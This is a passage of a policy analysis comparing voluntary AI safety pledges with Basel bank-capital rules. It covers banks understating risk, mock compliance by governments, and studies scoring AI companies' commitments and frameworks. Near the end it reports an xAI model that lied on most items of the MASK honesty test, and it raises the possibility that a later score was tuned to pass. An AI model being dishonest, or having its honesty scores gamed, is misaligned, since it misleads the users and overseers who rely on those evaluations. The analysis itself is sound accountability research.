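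Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will lead the next Congress, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published proposals for regulation. LaCasse reports that Bill Gates has also sent Congress a seven-point plan. The plan would require safety disclosures, which leading developers already make, and create a standalone AI regulator, which no company can set up for itself. If Congress kept the disclosures but dropped the regulator, that would be some evidence for the ceiling claim, especially if the companies had lobbied against the regulator.

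### What comparison would settle the question

The AI cases can't show what would have happened without the pledges. Legislators in Sacramento and Washington could read the same Seoul pledge and the same published company frameworks. California passed a law and Congress did not, so something other than the pledges must explain the difference. The pledges could still have sped up both legislatures, or slowed both down.

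The experiments suggest that pledges may help laws that copy them and hurt laws that go further. The history of AI legislation is consistent with this, but also with pledges having no effect.

Counting how often laws follow pledges would mislead, because companies have most reason to make pledges where a law is already likely. Suppose a law on model testing has a 60 percent chance of passing and a law on labeling AI images has a 20 percent chance. Companies make a pledge about testing, which cuts the chance of that law to 40 percent. A researcher who looked at many such cases would find that laws passed twice as often where companies had made pledges, and might conclude that pledges encourage laws. In fact, the pledges had cut the chance of a law by a third.

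A better study would compare state bills on frontier safety with bills on chatbots, before and after the Joint Commitment. State legislatures have been busy with chatbots and automated decisions, which the accord barely touches. Suppose that 30 percent of bills on each subject got out of committee before the accord, and that afterwards the figure was 25 percent for frontier safety and 45 percent for chatbots. The rate for frontier safety fell by only 5 points, but it would have been 20 points higher if it had followed the trend for chatbots, and that gap would be evidence of delay.

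The weakness of this method is that the two subjects might have diverged even without the accord. The Hugging Face incident probably drew more attention to frontier safety than to chatbots, which could hide a delay that the accord caused.

An experiment on legislators would avoid the problem. Researchers could send all of the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States the same briefing on frontier AI risks, and add an accurate page about the Joint Commitment for a randomly chosen half. They could then compare how many in each half sponsored or voted for a frontier safety bill over the following year. After 31 January, the page could also list which companies had met their deadlines, which would test whether kept pledges delay laws more than broken ones.

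Even this would measure only the effect of knowing about a pledge, not how companies' lobbyists use pledges or what happens when a president prefers a pledge to signing a bill.

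## What happened when bank supervisors adopted the banks' own risk models

In 1996, bank supervisors turned a voluntary industry method called value at risk into an international rule. The method estimates how much a bank could lose on the assets it trades, such as stocks, bonds and currencies. Researchers have since measured what banks did with it. AI pledges and laws are only a few years old, so the banking rule offers a longer record to study.

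### From J.P. Morgan's model to an international rule

*Basel III C*, a Yale case study (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014), traces the idea to Bankers Trust in the late 1970s, where two managers began comparing the return on each deal with the most the bank was likely to lose on it. J.P. Morgan released its own version, RiskMetrics, in 1994, and much of the industry built on it.

J.P. Morgan made RiskMetrics easy to copy. According to Glasserman's *Value at Risk (A)* (1999), the bank put it on the web for free in May 1995, with the data, a 280-page manual and a calculator, and software companies soon built products around it. By contrast, an AI company that copies a rival's safety framework usually gets the written document but not the tests that go with it.

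In April 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from twelve countries, had proposed a different plan, which would set standard formulas for the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Banks often prefer to hold less of it because it is expensive. They objected that the formulas ignored their more accurate models, gave too little credit for spreading risks, and would make them measure the same risk twice.

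In 1994 the Basel Committee tested banks' risk models by having fifteen banks run an identical portfolio of about 350 positions through their own systems. The raw risk estimates differed widely. The Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) explains that some banks had misread the portfolio and that the banks handled options differently. After the Committee allowed for this, slightly more than half of the estimates were close together. The Committee found this reassuring enough to let banks use their own models, subject to conditions.

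The Basel Committee's *Proposal to issue a Supplement to the Basle Capital Accord* (1995) kept an amended version of the 1993 plan's formulas for banks without a suitable model. The director of one industry group told American Banker that the new approach was "a great step forward". The Committee adopted it in January 1996, and it took full effect in the United States two years later.

This sequence fits the first-draft view better than anything in AI so far. The supervisors tried out the industry's method before adopting it, and they replaced some of the banks' settings with stricter ones. The Committee required a confidence level of 99 percent, where banks had been using 90 to 99; a ten-day horizon, where many had looked one day ahead; and at least a year of past prices, where some had used only a few months. A bank also had to have a risk-control unit independent of its traders and use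 the model in its daily management. SB 53 sets no comparable minimum for an AI company's tests.

The rule may have cost the banks little, though, as the ceiling claim would predict. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, estimated that the main new charge would raise required capital by only 1.5 to 7.5 percent at five large US banking companies. A related change to the older rules would offset part of this increase and might leave some companies needing less capital than before.

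### How value at risk works

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day, 99 percent value at risk is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100.

Take a portfolio worth $100 million with a daily volatility of 1 percent, which means that the standard deviation of its daily gains and losses is $1 million. If those gains and losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the loss exceeds 2.33 standard deviations on 1 percent of days. The calculation is then:

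- One-day value at risk: 2.33 × $1 million = $2.33 million
- Ten-day value at risk: $2.33 million × √10 = $7.37 million
- Required capital: 3 × $7.37 million = $22.1 million

The second step multiplies the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16, rather than by ten, because good and bad days partly cancel out. In practice, the rule applied the multiplier of three to the average ten-day figure over the previous 60 trading days.

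Banks disliked the multiplier more than any other part of the rule. Some argued that a bank with a demonstrably accurate model should have a multiplier of one. Hendricks and Hirtle, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, replied that even a bank with a perfect model would then lose more than its required capital about once every four years. The models also relied on recent prices, which might not include a crash.

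Supervisors could instead have asked for a much more extreme estimate, such as the loss a bank would exceed only once in 100,000 periods. Hendricks and Hirtle thought this would introduce "a false sense of precision", because losses that large are too rare for anyone to check the estimate. The rule therefore used an estimate that supervisors could test, with a crude multiplier to cover rarer losses.

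### Checking the model against losses

Many banks already backtested their models, comparing the estimates with later profits and losses. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made this compulsory. Every trading day, the bank compares its one-day value at risk with what it gained or lost. A loss larger than the estimate is a breach. An accurate 99 percent model should have an average of 2.5 breaches in 250 trading days, or about a year.

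| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital for the example portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | $22.1 million |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | $25.1 million to $28.4 million |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | $29.5 million |

A bank in the yellow zone could avoid the higher multiplier by showing, for example, that its model was sound and it had been unlucky. The burden of proof was on the bank, whereas under SB 53 California's Attorney General has to show that a developer broke its own framework.

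The Committee acknowledged that the test was weak. An accurate model has a 10.8 percent chance of five or more breaches in a year, so some accurate models end up in the yellow zone. A model has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone even if the bank's losses exceed its estimate twice as often as they should.

A bank could therefore gain by understating its risk slightly. If the bank in the example reported its volatility as 0.9 percent, it would need about $2.2 million less capital. It could expect four or five breaches a year and would stay in the green zone slightly more than half the time.

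The multiplier alone couldn't deter a large understatement either. If the bank reported half its true volatility, it would have about 30 breaches a year, well into the red zone. But even with a multiplier of four, its required capital would be only $14.7 million, a third less than an honest bank's. The real deterrent was the supervisor's power to order the bank to repair its model or stop using it.

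### What happened in the financial crisis

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) collected breaches from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should have about 0.63 breaches per quarter. UBS had 25 in one quarter, and the average across the banks was 0.09 per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013.

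The average for the whole period was 0.54, close to the expected number. But the models overstated risk in calm years and badly understated it in the crisis, so an inspector who looked only at the average would have wrongly thought they worked well. In *Taking exception*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, Jeffery also noticed that banks were reporting far fewer breaches than expected. One possible reason is that banks could count customer fees in their daily results, which can hide a trading loss.

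The breaches of 2007 to 2009 don't show that banks cheated, because even a model built in good faith on data from calm markets will fail when prices suddenly start to swing. Researchers looking for cheating had to find banks that gained more than others from a low risk estimate.

### Whether banks shaded their models

Begley and colleagues reasoned that a bank gains most from a low risk estimate when its equity, the owners' stake, is low and raising more would be expensive. They compared each bank with its own record and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the sample average. Riskier trading doesn't explain this, because an accurate model's estimate would have risen with the risk.

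Banks that lost equity in the crisis might simply have had worse models. To address this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the line between the green and yellow zones. Those just above it had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues argue that these banks were already under extra scrutiny and so had less to lose from further breaches. The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because a bank that has just had five breaches may have a model that is still failing in the same turbulent market.

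The evidence from loans is stronger. From 2007, the next version of the Basel rules let banks use their own models for credit risk, the risk that a borrower doesn't repay. German banks moved to the new rules one group of loans at a time, as supervisors approved each model. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this gradual change, along with loan records from Germany's central bank up to 2012.

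Researchers looked at companies that had each borrowed from two banks, where both banks estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year but only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank had to hold. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than the other banks' estimates for the same companies, which cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

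Banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, so they seem to have known that these loans weren't safer. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for loans under the new system, an increase of 76 percent.

When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate didn't change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have lowered old estimates by hand. The underestimates were worse for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

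Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) examined syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower together, so their risk estimates should be similar. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) found that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods for calculating value at risk. A bank can thus reduce its reported risk through choices that the rules allow.

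No single study proves intent, but together the studies cover trading and lending and use different comparisons, so it would be difficult to explain all their findings as honest mistakes by the banks.

The banks' models also continued to give different results. In 2013 the Basel Committee ran an exercise much like the one in 1994, this time with 17 banks. McNamara and colleagues report that for one highly diversified portfolio, the models' capital requirements ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Some of this variety is useful, because banks that all used the same model would all make the same mistake. But if the highest figure was right, the bank with the lowest would have held less than a third of the capital it needed.

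Some banks kept the regulatory model separate from their own decisions. McNamara and colleagues cite an unnamed executive whose bank ran one model for its own use and another to satisfy the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. This is a clear case of decoupling, but not necessarily of box-ticking, because the bank may have thought its own model was better. *Risk Management and Regulation* describes the opposite tendency, with banks' own risk management moving toward the regulatory measure after 1996.

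Supervisors had trouble matching the banks' expertise. In 1997 Hendricks and Hirtle expected the models to become easier to check as more people learned how they worked. After the crisis, the Comptroller's office increased its team of quantitative economists from 31 to 53, but large banks offered starting salaries several times higher than the government's.

### What replaced value at risk

The Basel Committee first added a second value-at-risk figure, calculated from a year of severe market stress. It later replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. For the $100 million portfolio, the one-day expected shortfall is $2.34 million, almost the same as the value at risk, because a normal distribution has few extreme losses.

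Value at risk and expected shortfall differ more when extreme losses are possible. Imagine two portfolios that each have a value at risk of $2.33 million. On their worst days, one loses $3 million and the other loses $50 million. Expected shortfall is far higher for the second, but value at risk is the same because it does not measure the size of losses beyond the cutoff.

Banks can still use their own models, but the Basel Committee has limited how much capital they can save by doing so. A bank that uses its own models must count its total risk as at least 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give $40 billion, the bank has to hold capital against at least $29 billion. Banks also still have to backtest their models, and the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* now applies backtesting to individual trading desks as well.

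National regulators have been slow to put these changes into law. The Committee published the floor in 2017, and US agencies were still proposing new capital rules on 19 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary on a Columbia Law School blog. This history supports the first-draft view's prediction that later rules will demand more than the first ones. However, it took a financial crisis to produce the stricter rules, and more than 15 years later regulators have still not fully adopted them.

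### Why AI evaluations are harder to check

A bank's risk model can be compared with its actual losses every trading day. If a bank says that losses will exceed its estimate on one day in 100 but the true rate is one in 20, the bank has a 99.5 percent chance of leaving the green zone within a year.

Suppose an AI company estimates a one in 100 chance each year that its model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and the true chance is one in 20, as it was for the bank. There is a 60 percent chance that ten years will pass without an attack. The company's estimate would then look sound even though it was wrong by the same factor as the bank's. In practice, the company would also have replaced the model many times in those ten years.

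Some parts of an AI company's safety work do produce frequent results. Before a launch, a developer could forecast how many ways around its safeguards outsiders will find in the first three months, then publish the actual number. This would test its safeguards and its judgment, but not its claim that a model cannot help someone make a pathogen.

AI regulators could also repeat the 1994 exercise by giving several developers' evaluation teams the same model and comparing the results. If one team found that the model had crossed a threshold in biology and another found that it hadn't, regulators would know that at least one set of tests was unreliable, without waiting for a disaster. Agreement would be less informative, since all the teams could make the same mistake.

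The German loan study is also relevant to AI companies' incentives, given the pressure Karnofsky felt over the results of Anthropic's tests. The German banks that underestimated risk did so only where it affected their capital. This is a good argument for having dangerous-capability tests run by people who don't lose money if the launch is late.

### The limits of the Basel analogy

Some researchers want AI regulators to borrow more from bank supervision. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes giving three scores to each model that companies use internally and requiring stronger safeguards when the scores are bad.

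One score counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. For example, 100 hours by a fully independent tester would count as 100 if the tester could examine the model's internal workings, but only as 20 if the tester used the public version. Mehta describes these weights as placeholders.

He expects companies to try to improve their scores without reducing the danger, as banks did. His remedies include standard scoring tables, outside audits, and publishing the company's own score next to the standard one.

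Mehta also sets out four ways in which the comparison with banks breaks down:

- A bank's capital appears on a balance sheet that accountants can check. AI capability has no equivalent.
- Investors and trading partners constantly reprice a bank's risk. No market does this for the danger from an AI company's models.
- AI capabilities change within weeks or months, while credit cycles last years, so supervisors have less time to react.
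- A central bank can lend to banks in a crisis. Nobody has a comparable way to rescue the situation once a dangerous AI system has spread.

The market gave bank supervisors only limited help, since investors also misjudged many banks before 2007. The lack of a rescuer is a more serious problem for AI regulators. Bank supervisors were able to learn from a failed rule because governments could contain the damage, though at great cost. AI regulators might not get the same chance.

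Mehta acknowledges that ratios and tiers might give AI regulation the appearance of rigor without the conditions that make them work in banking, which is the strongest objection to his plan. He answers that regulators should treat the scores as provisional and test them in pilot exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model. But the exercises he describes mainly measure how quickly people respond and how well they share information, so a company could do well in all of them even if its scores bore no relation to the harm its models could cause.

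## How banking standards spread between countries, and when adoption was only on paper

Banks could mislead their supervisors about risk, and governments could mislead investors and other governments by adopting the Basel rules without enforcing them.

The Basel Committee has no legal power over any country. Its standards are soft law. Members agree to do their best to write them into national rules, and other countries can ignore them. Few ignored Basel I, the 1988 standard. *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019) reports that by the late 1990s more than 100 countries outside the Committee had based their banking rules on it.

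Basel II, from 2004, was a less obvious choice for a small country because the Committee designed it for large international banks. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020) cites an estimate that a competent clerk could work out a bank's required capital under Basel I on the back of an envelope, while a large bank might need more than 200 million calculations under Basel II. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) told developing countries with few supervisors to get the basics right first. Yet by 2015, 71 of 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee had adopted at least one of Basel II's ten components. The average was about 3.5 components, mostly the simpler ones.

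### Why countries adopted rules written for other people's banks

In January 2016, three days after other countries lifted economic sanctions on Iran, the governor of its central bank said he would move quickly to adopt the latest Basel standards. He wanted foreign lenders to deal with Iranian banks again.

Access to foreign markets gave governments a similar reason. The US Federal Reserve can license a foreign bank only if the bank's home country supervises it comprehensively, and in the 2000s American and European officials used Basel standards as a reference point in judging this. *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?* (Chey, 2007) argues that South Korea and Taiwan adopted Basel I less because of market forces than because their regulators feared that foreign governments would shut out banks that didn't comply.

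Investors also influence adoption, because they can't easily judge a bank in a country they barely know. *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) reports that politicians in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda promoted Basel II and III as part of their plans to build financial centers.

The IMF had encouraged all countries to adopt Basel I, but its advice on Basel II was inconsistent. Belize said in a survey that it was holding off on adoption because the IMF had directly advised it to. In francophone West Africa, the IMF strongly encouraged adoption.

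Finally, supervisors copy one another. They meet in regional networks and compare their approaches, and a supervisor who followed international best practice is harder to blame when a bank fails. The Committee's own members were only expected to adopt Basel II by 2007, so a country that copied it in 2008 had almost no evidence of how well it worked. Jones's project interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers and experts in eleven countries and regions, and found that reducing financial risk was rarely the main reason for adoption.

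### Which links predicted adoption

Jones and Zeitz used a spatial model in which countries are connected by four kinds of link (banks, supervisors, investors and trade) rather than by distance. For each country and each kind of link, they calculated the average number of Basel II components that the linked countries had adopted. If a country's banks operate in two other countries, which have adopted four and eight components, its score for the banking link is six. They then checked whether countries with higher scores had adopted more components themselves, after allowing for region, corruption, the size of the financial sector, recent IMF agreements and several other factors.

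They treated countries with the same credit rating as competitors for investment. They also included trading partners as a check, since a strong effect there would have suggested that they were only measuring openness to the world economy.

| Link | 2008, 96 countries | 2013, 65 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors in the same networks | 1.09 more components for each extra one among peers | No clear effect |
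| The country's own banks abroad | 0.57 more for each extra one among host countries | No clear effect |
| Competition for investment | No clear effect | 0.83 more for every three extra among competitors |
| Foreign banks in the country | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Trade | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The two effects in 2008 were closer in size than the table suggests, because countries' scores varied more for banks abroad than for networks. A country one standard deviation above the average on the network measure had adopted about 0.9 more of the ten components, compared with about 0.7 more for banks abroad. Domestic factors, such as how far a few large banks dominated the market, mattered about as much.

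Surprisingly, Jones and Zeitz found that hosting banks from countries that had adopted much of Basel II had no clear effect on a country's own adoption, once the other factors were in the model. Their opening example does fit such an effect. Colombia and Madagascar each hosted six foreign-owned banks in 2008, but Colombia's came from countries that had adopted much of Basel II, while Madagascar's came partly from Mali and Mauritius. Colombia had adopted six components and Madagascar one. Jones's case studies suggest the effect was unclear across the whole sample because foreign banks mostly adapted to local conditions and didn't lobby for complicated rules.

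The network result is the most reliable for 2008 because it also appears when Jones and Zeitz use a different statistical method, while the result for banks abroad does not. They reasonably object that the alternative method either adds Committee members, which had already agreed to adopt, or leaves out links to them. The change by 2013 probably reflects which countries were left in the sample. The Committee had admitted China, Brazil and other large economies in 2009, and the smaller countries still outside had fewer banks abroad. Supervisors in the same network may also have faced similar problems and reached the same answer separately, and controlling for region only partly rules this out.

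All of this concerns the rules a country adopted on paper, mostly as its own regulator reported them.

### When a government adopts a rule it can't afford

Western officials blamed the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 on weak supervision, and governments in the region promised to adopt international standards. In *Governing finance*, Walter (2008) found varying degrees of mock compliance, or adoption only on paper, in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand.

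His explanation, which he set out earlier in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (Walter, 2004), rests on three conditions. First, compliance must be expensive for private companies. A rule that makes banks admit their bad loans can ruin weak banks and their borrowers immediately, while the benefit, a safer financial system, comes later and is spread over everyone. Second, the government must face outside pressure, or it would simply refuse to adopt the rule. Third, outsiders must find it hard to see what banks and supervisors do. A government in this position can adopt the rule to satisfy foreign investors, then satisfy its banks by not enforcing it (regulatory forbearance).

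A severe crisis makes this more likely because it raises the pressure and the cost together.

Forbearance is easy to confuse with incapacity, because a rule can also fail when a supervisor lacks the staff to enforce it or when banks evade it. A government that has promised reforms to the IMF has good reason to blame one of these problems rather than admit to forbearance.

Walter first compared two standards. By the end of 2003, eight of ten major East Asian economies met the IMF's standard for publishing economic data, which anyone could check on a website. None had fully adopted international or US accounting rules, which were costly for companies and hard to monitor. This comparison is a weak test of his theory because the data standard was cheap as well as easy to check, and either feature could explain the difference. Failing to adopt the accounting rules is also different from claiming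 to follow them and not doing so.

His evidence on bank capital is better. Nearly every country claimed to follow the Basel minimum, so he compared official capital ratios with the strength ratings, from A (strongest) to E, that the credit-rating agency Moody's gave the banks.

| | Official capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's rating, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
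| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D- |
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| United States | 12.4% | B |

On paper, Indonesia's banks were much safer than America's. Moody's gave them its lowest grade.

### Solvent in Bangkok, insolvent in Singapore

Thailand shows how the official figures could be so wrong. Like most of its neighbors, it adopted the standard rule that a loan is non-performing once payments are three months late. Banks must set money aside against such loans, which reduces their capital.

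Thai supervisors then made it easy for banks to reclassify bad loans as healthy. If a bank restructured a loan, for example by giving the borrower longer to pay, it could move the loan out of the worst categories as soon as both sides signed. After three months of payments, the loan counted as healthy, while the United States required six months. On 10 April 2000 Thailand relaxed the rule further by letting banks count some restructured loans as healthy immediately. Banks didn't have to report how many of these loans they had, and many went bad again.

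Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion, has $110 million to absorb losses, and must set aside half the value of its bad loans. If 5.8 percent of the loans are bad, it sets aside $29 million and has $81 million left. If 27.7 percent are bad, it must set aside $138.5 million, which is $28.5 million more than it has.

Those percentages come from a real bank, Thai Danu, though the other numbers are invented. Thai Danu belonged to DBS, a Singapore banking group, and Singapore's regulator made DBS explain in its accounts how Thai rules differed from Singapore's. At the end of 2001, 5.8 percent of Thai Danu's loans were bad under Thai rules and 27.7 percent under Singapore's. The bank was solvent only under Thai rules. Another Singapore-owned bank in Thailand showed a very similar gap.

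So although foreign ownership did little to spread Basel II in Jones and Zeitz's study, in Thailand it brought the forbearance to light.

More than half of the core capital of Japan's major banks consisted of expected tax savings from past losses, which are worth something only if a bank later makes a profit. In March 2003 the auditors of Resona, a major bank, refused to accept the bank's figure for these savings. Its capital ratio immediately collapsed, and the government had to bail it out.

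Walter gives reasons for forbearance other than dishonesty. If Japan had adopted just the US limit on these tax savings, it would probably have had to rescue, nationalize or close most of its important banks. He also explains that the IMF might keep quiet because publicly saying that a country's banks are short of capital could start a bank run and damage the IMF's relations with the government.

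### Enforcement at home

*Compliance with international regulatory regimes* (Chey, 2006) examines compliance with Basel I in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from 1988 to 2003. All three formally complied for most of that time. Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout, while Taiwan's was largely real in the early 1990s and South Korea's from the late 1990s. Chey found that foreign and market pressure helped to produce formal compliance but wasn't enough to produce real compliance. Real compliance also required domestic enforcement, which depended on whether the regulator was independent, who would bear the losses, and whether the authorities could cope with banks that didn't meet the standard.

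South Korea does not fit Walter's theory well. The theory implies that its deep crisis should have widened the gap between rules and conduct, but Chey dates the improvement to the same years. Walter and Chey disagree less than it seems, because Walter's book also covers corporate governance and financial disclosure in South Korea, and in 2004 he already thought the country's gap on bank capital was smaller than Thailand's or Indonesia's. Still, the case suggests that a crisis can also help a government enforce rules it had previously avoided.

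More recent cases fit Walter's account better. Jones classifies Nigeria, Angola and Vietnam as mock compliers with Basel II and III. Nigeria's regulators and its large international banks wanted the standards, but strict enforcement would have forced the regulators to act against several fragile domestic banks. Angola's banks lent to political insiders, often without collateral, while the government needed to keep the country's links to foreign banks. Counting adopted rules wouldn't have distinguished Angola from Bolivia, which Jones doesn't class as a mock complier, because by January 2019 each had adopted five of the 18 components she counted.

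### What peer review changed

According to Walter's *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* (2014), the major countries had for years an unspoken agreement not to look closely at how each of them carried out the Basel standards. In 2012 the Basel Committee began reviewing whether its members' rules were on time, complete and consistent with Basel III. Walter sees these reviews as part of a hardening of the standards, which nonetheless remain soft law.

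The reviewers do not let strictness in one area make up for a gap in another. This is sensible, because a high minimum capital ratio means little if banks can hide their bad loans. By 2010, 53 of 132 countries required more capital than Basel did, but Walter warns that some of this extra strictness may not be real.

Outsiders now examine countries' bank regulation and supervision much more than they did in the early 2000s, as Indonesia shows. In early 2004, neither the IMF nor the World Bank had published any assessment of Indonesia's banking supervision. The IMF published a detailed one in 2012. The Basel Committee assessed the country's capital rules in *Assessment of Basel III risk-based capital regulations* (2016), and the IMF published another detailed assessment of its banking supervision, *Indonesia Financial Sector Assessment Program*, in 2024.

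The Committee's program mainly compares a country's rules with the standard, so it is better at finding a missing rule than an unenforced one. It might not have caught Thailand's supervisors ignoring violations. The program doesn't cover countries outside the Committee, as Beck and colleagues note, and these include many of the countries with the fewest supervisors.

### Copying a frontier AI law

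A country that copies California's or the EU's rules on frontier AI could face the same temptations. One simple reading of the banking cases is that countries are more likely to adopt a rule when they are under pressure to do so, and that people are more likely to follow it when others can see whether they do.

Pressure explains the spread of Basel II fairly well if it includes what investors expect and what supervisors in other countries are doing. Direct orders from powerful governments or the IMF explain much less.

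Cost seems to determine whether a government wants to overlook noncompliance, while outside observation matters most when the observer can act on what it sees. Singapore enforced strict rules because its banks could afford them, even though outsiders could not easily observe those banks. In Thailand, observation alone didn't change much. A year after DBS disclosed the gap at Thai Danu, the figures were still 5.1 percent under Thai rules and 25.4 percent under Singapore's. Observation had more effect at Resona, in Japan, because its auditors could refuse to approve the accounts. Two other major Japanese banks reduced their own figures that year.

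The burden of adopting an AI safety law will depend on which developers are based in the country. A government with no frontier developer can easily copy another country's law and look responsible, though it may never have to enforce it. A government with one struggling national champion is closer to Thailand's position. It could require the company to publish a safety framework and then accept weak tests. Outsiders can confirm in minutes that the framework was published, but they can't check the quality of the tests that quickly.

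AI regulators have one advantage over bank supervisors. A developer often sells the same model in many countries, so two regulators can judge the same product, as Thailand and Singapore judged the same loans. If the EU's AI Office found a model's risks unacceptable and the developer's home regulator approved it, the disagreement would be a strong sign of forbearance by the home regulator. But the public might not learn of the disagreement, because under the EU code companies send their full reports to the AI Office privately. The public learned about Thai Danu because Singapore made the bank's owner publish both figures.

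## Whether AI companies do what they wrote, before and after the law

Researchers checking whether AI companies keep their promises have mostly had to rely on what the companies choose to publish. No regulator has made an AI company publish two sets of figures side by side, as Singapore made Thai Danu's owner do.

### The record on the 2023 pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises the Biden White House first announced in July 2023. Eight companies joined the original seven that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

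Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the pledge's own wording. For example, they split the promise to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy) into three items: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. A company earned a point for an item if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it was doing what the item described.

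The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about eight of a possible 48 points.

These figures may overstate how many promises the companies broke. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft. Some of the companies also build few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and ignored leaks and press reports. A company could earn a point for describing an insider-threat program well, even if it had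 barely staffed the program.

The pledge's wording adds to the uncertainty. The original seven companies made promises only about models more powerful overall than any then available. Read literally, the pledge did not cover a new model that was only as good as GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. They may have taken the pledge more seriously, or they may already have been doing most of what they pledged. To help settle such questions, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did about each commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

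### How much the frameworks promise

A second group of researchers scored the safety frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

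| Area | Median score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The right-hand column is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion. Its overall score would be 54 percent, three times the median.

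No company scored 25 percent or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, and their plans for keeping control of a model mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the criteria, which came from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, a coauthor of the study. Another group might have weighted them differently. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young, but the field's youth doesn't explain the governance results very well. A company can appoint a senior risk officer without a scientific breakthrough, yet only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

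A company can earn a high score by promising a lot, whether or not it has done any of it. The study is more informative about whether outsiders could detect a broken promise. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. A company that promises only to consider a pause keeps its promise even if it quickly decides against one. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own practice than at helping outsiders hold them to account. This is a problem for SB 53, which penalizes a company for breaking its framework.

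### Rules that turned out not to apply

xAI made one promise that was precise enough to check. Its first framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher reports that the fuller version came out that August, six months late, and ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent.

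xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model can act on a computer. An exemption for coding models might still be defensible, but it is worth much less when a company invokes it for a model that has already failed. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. The new model may really have been more honest, or xAI may have worked on the score.

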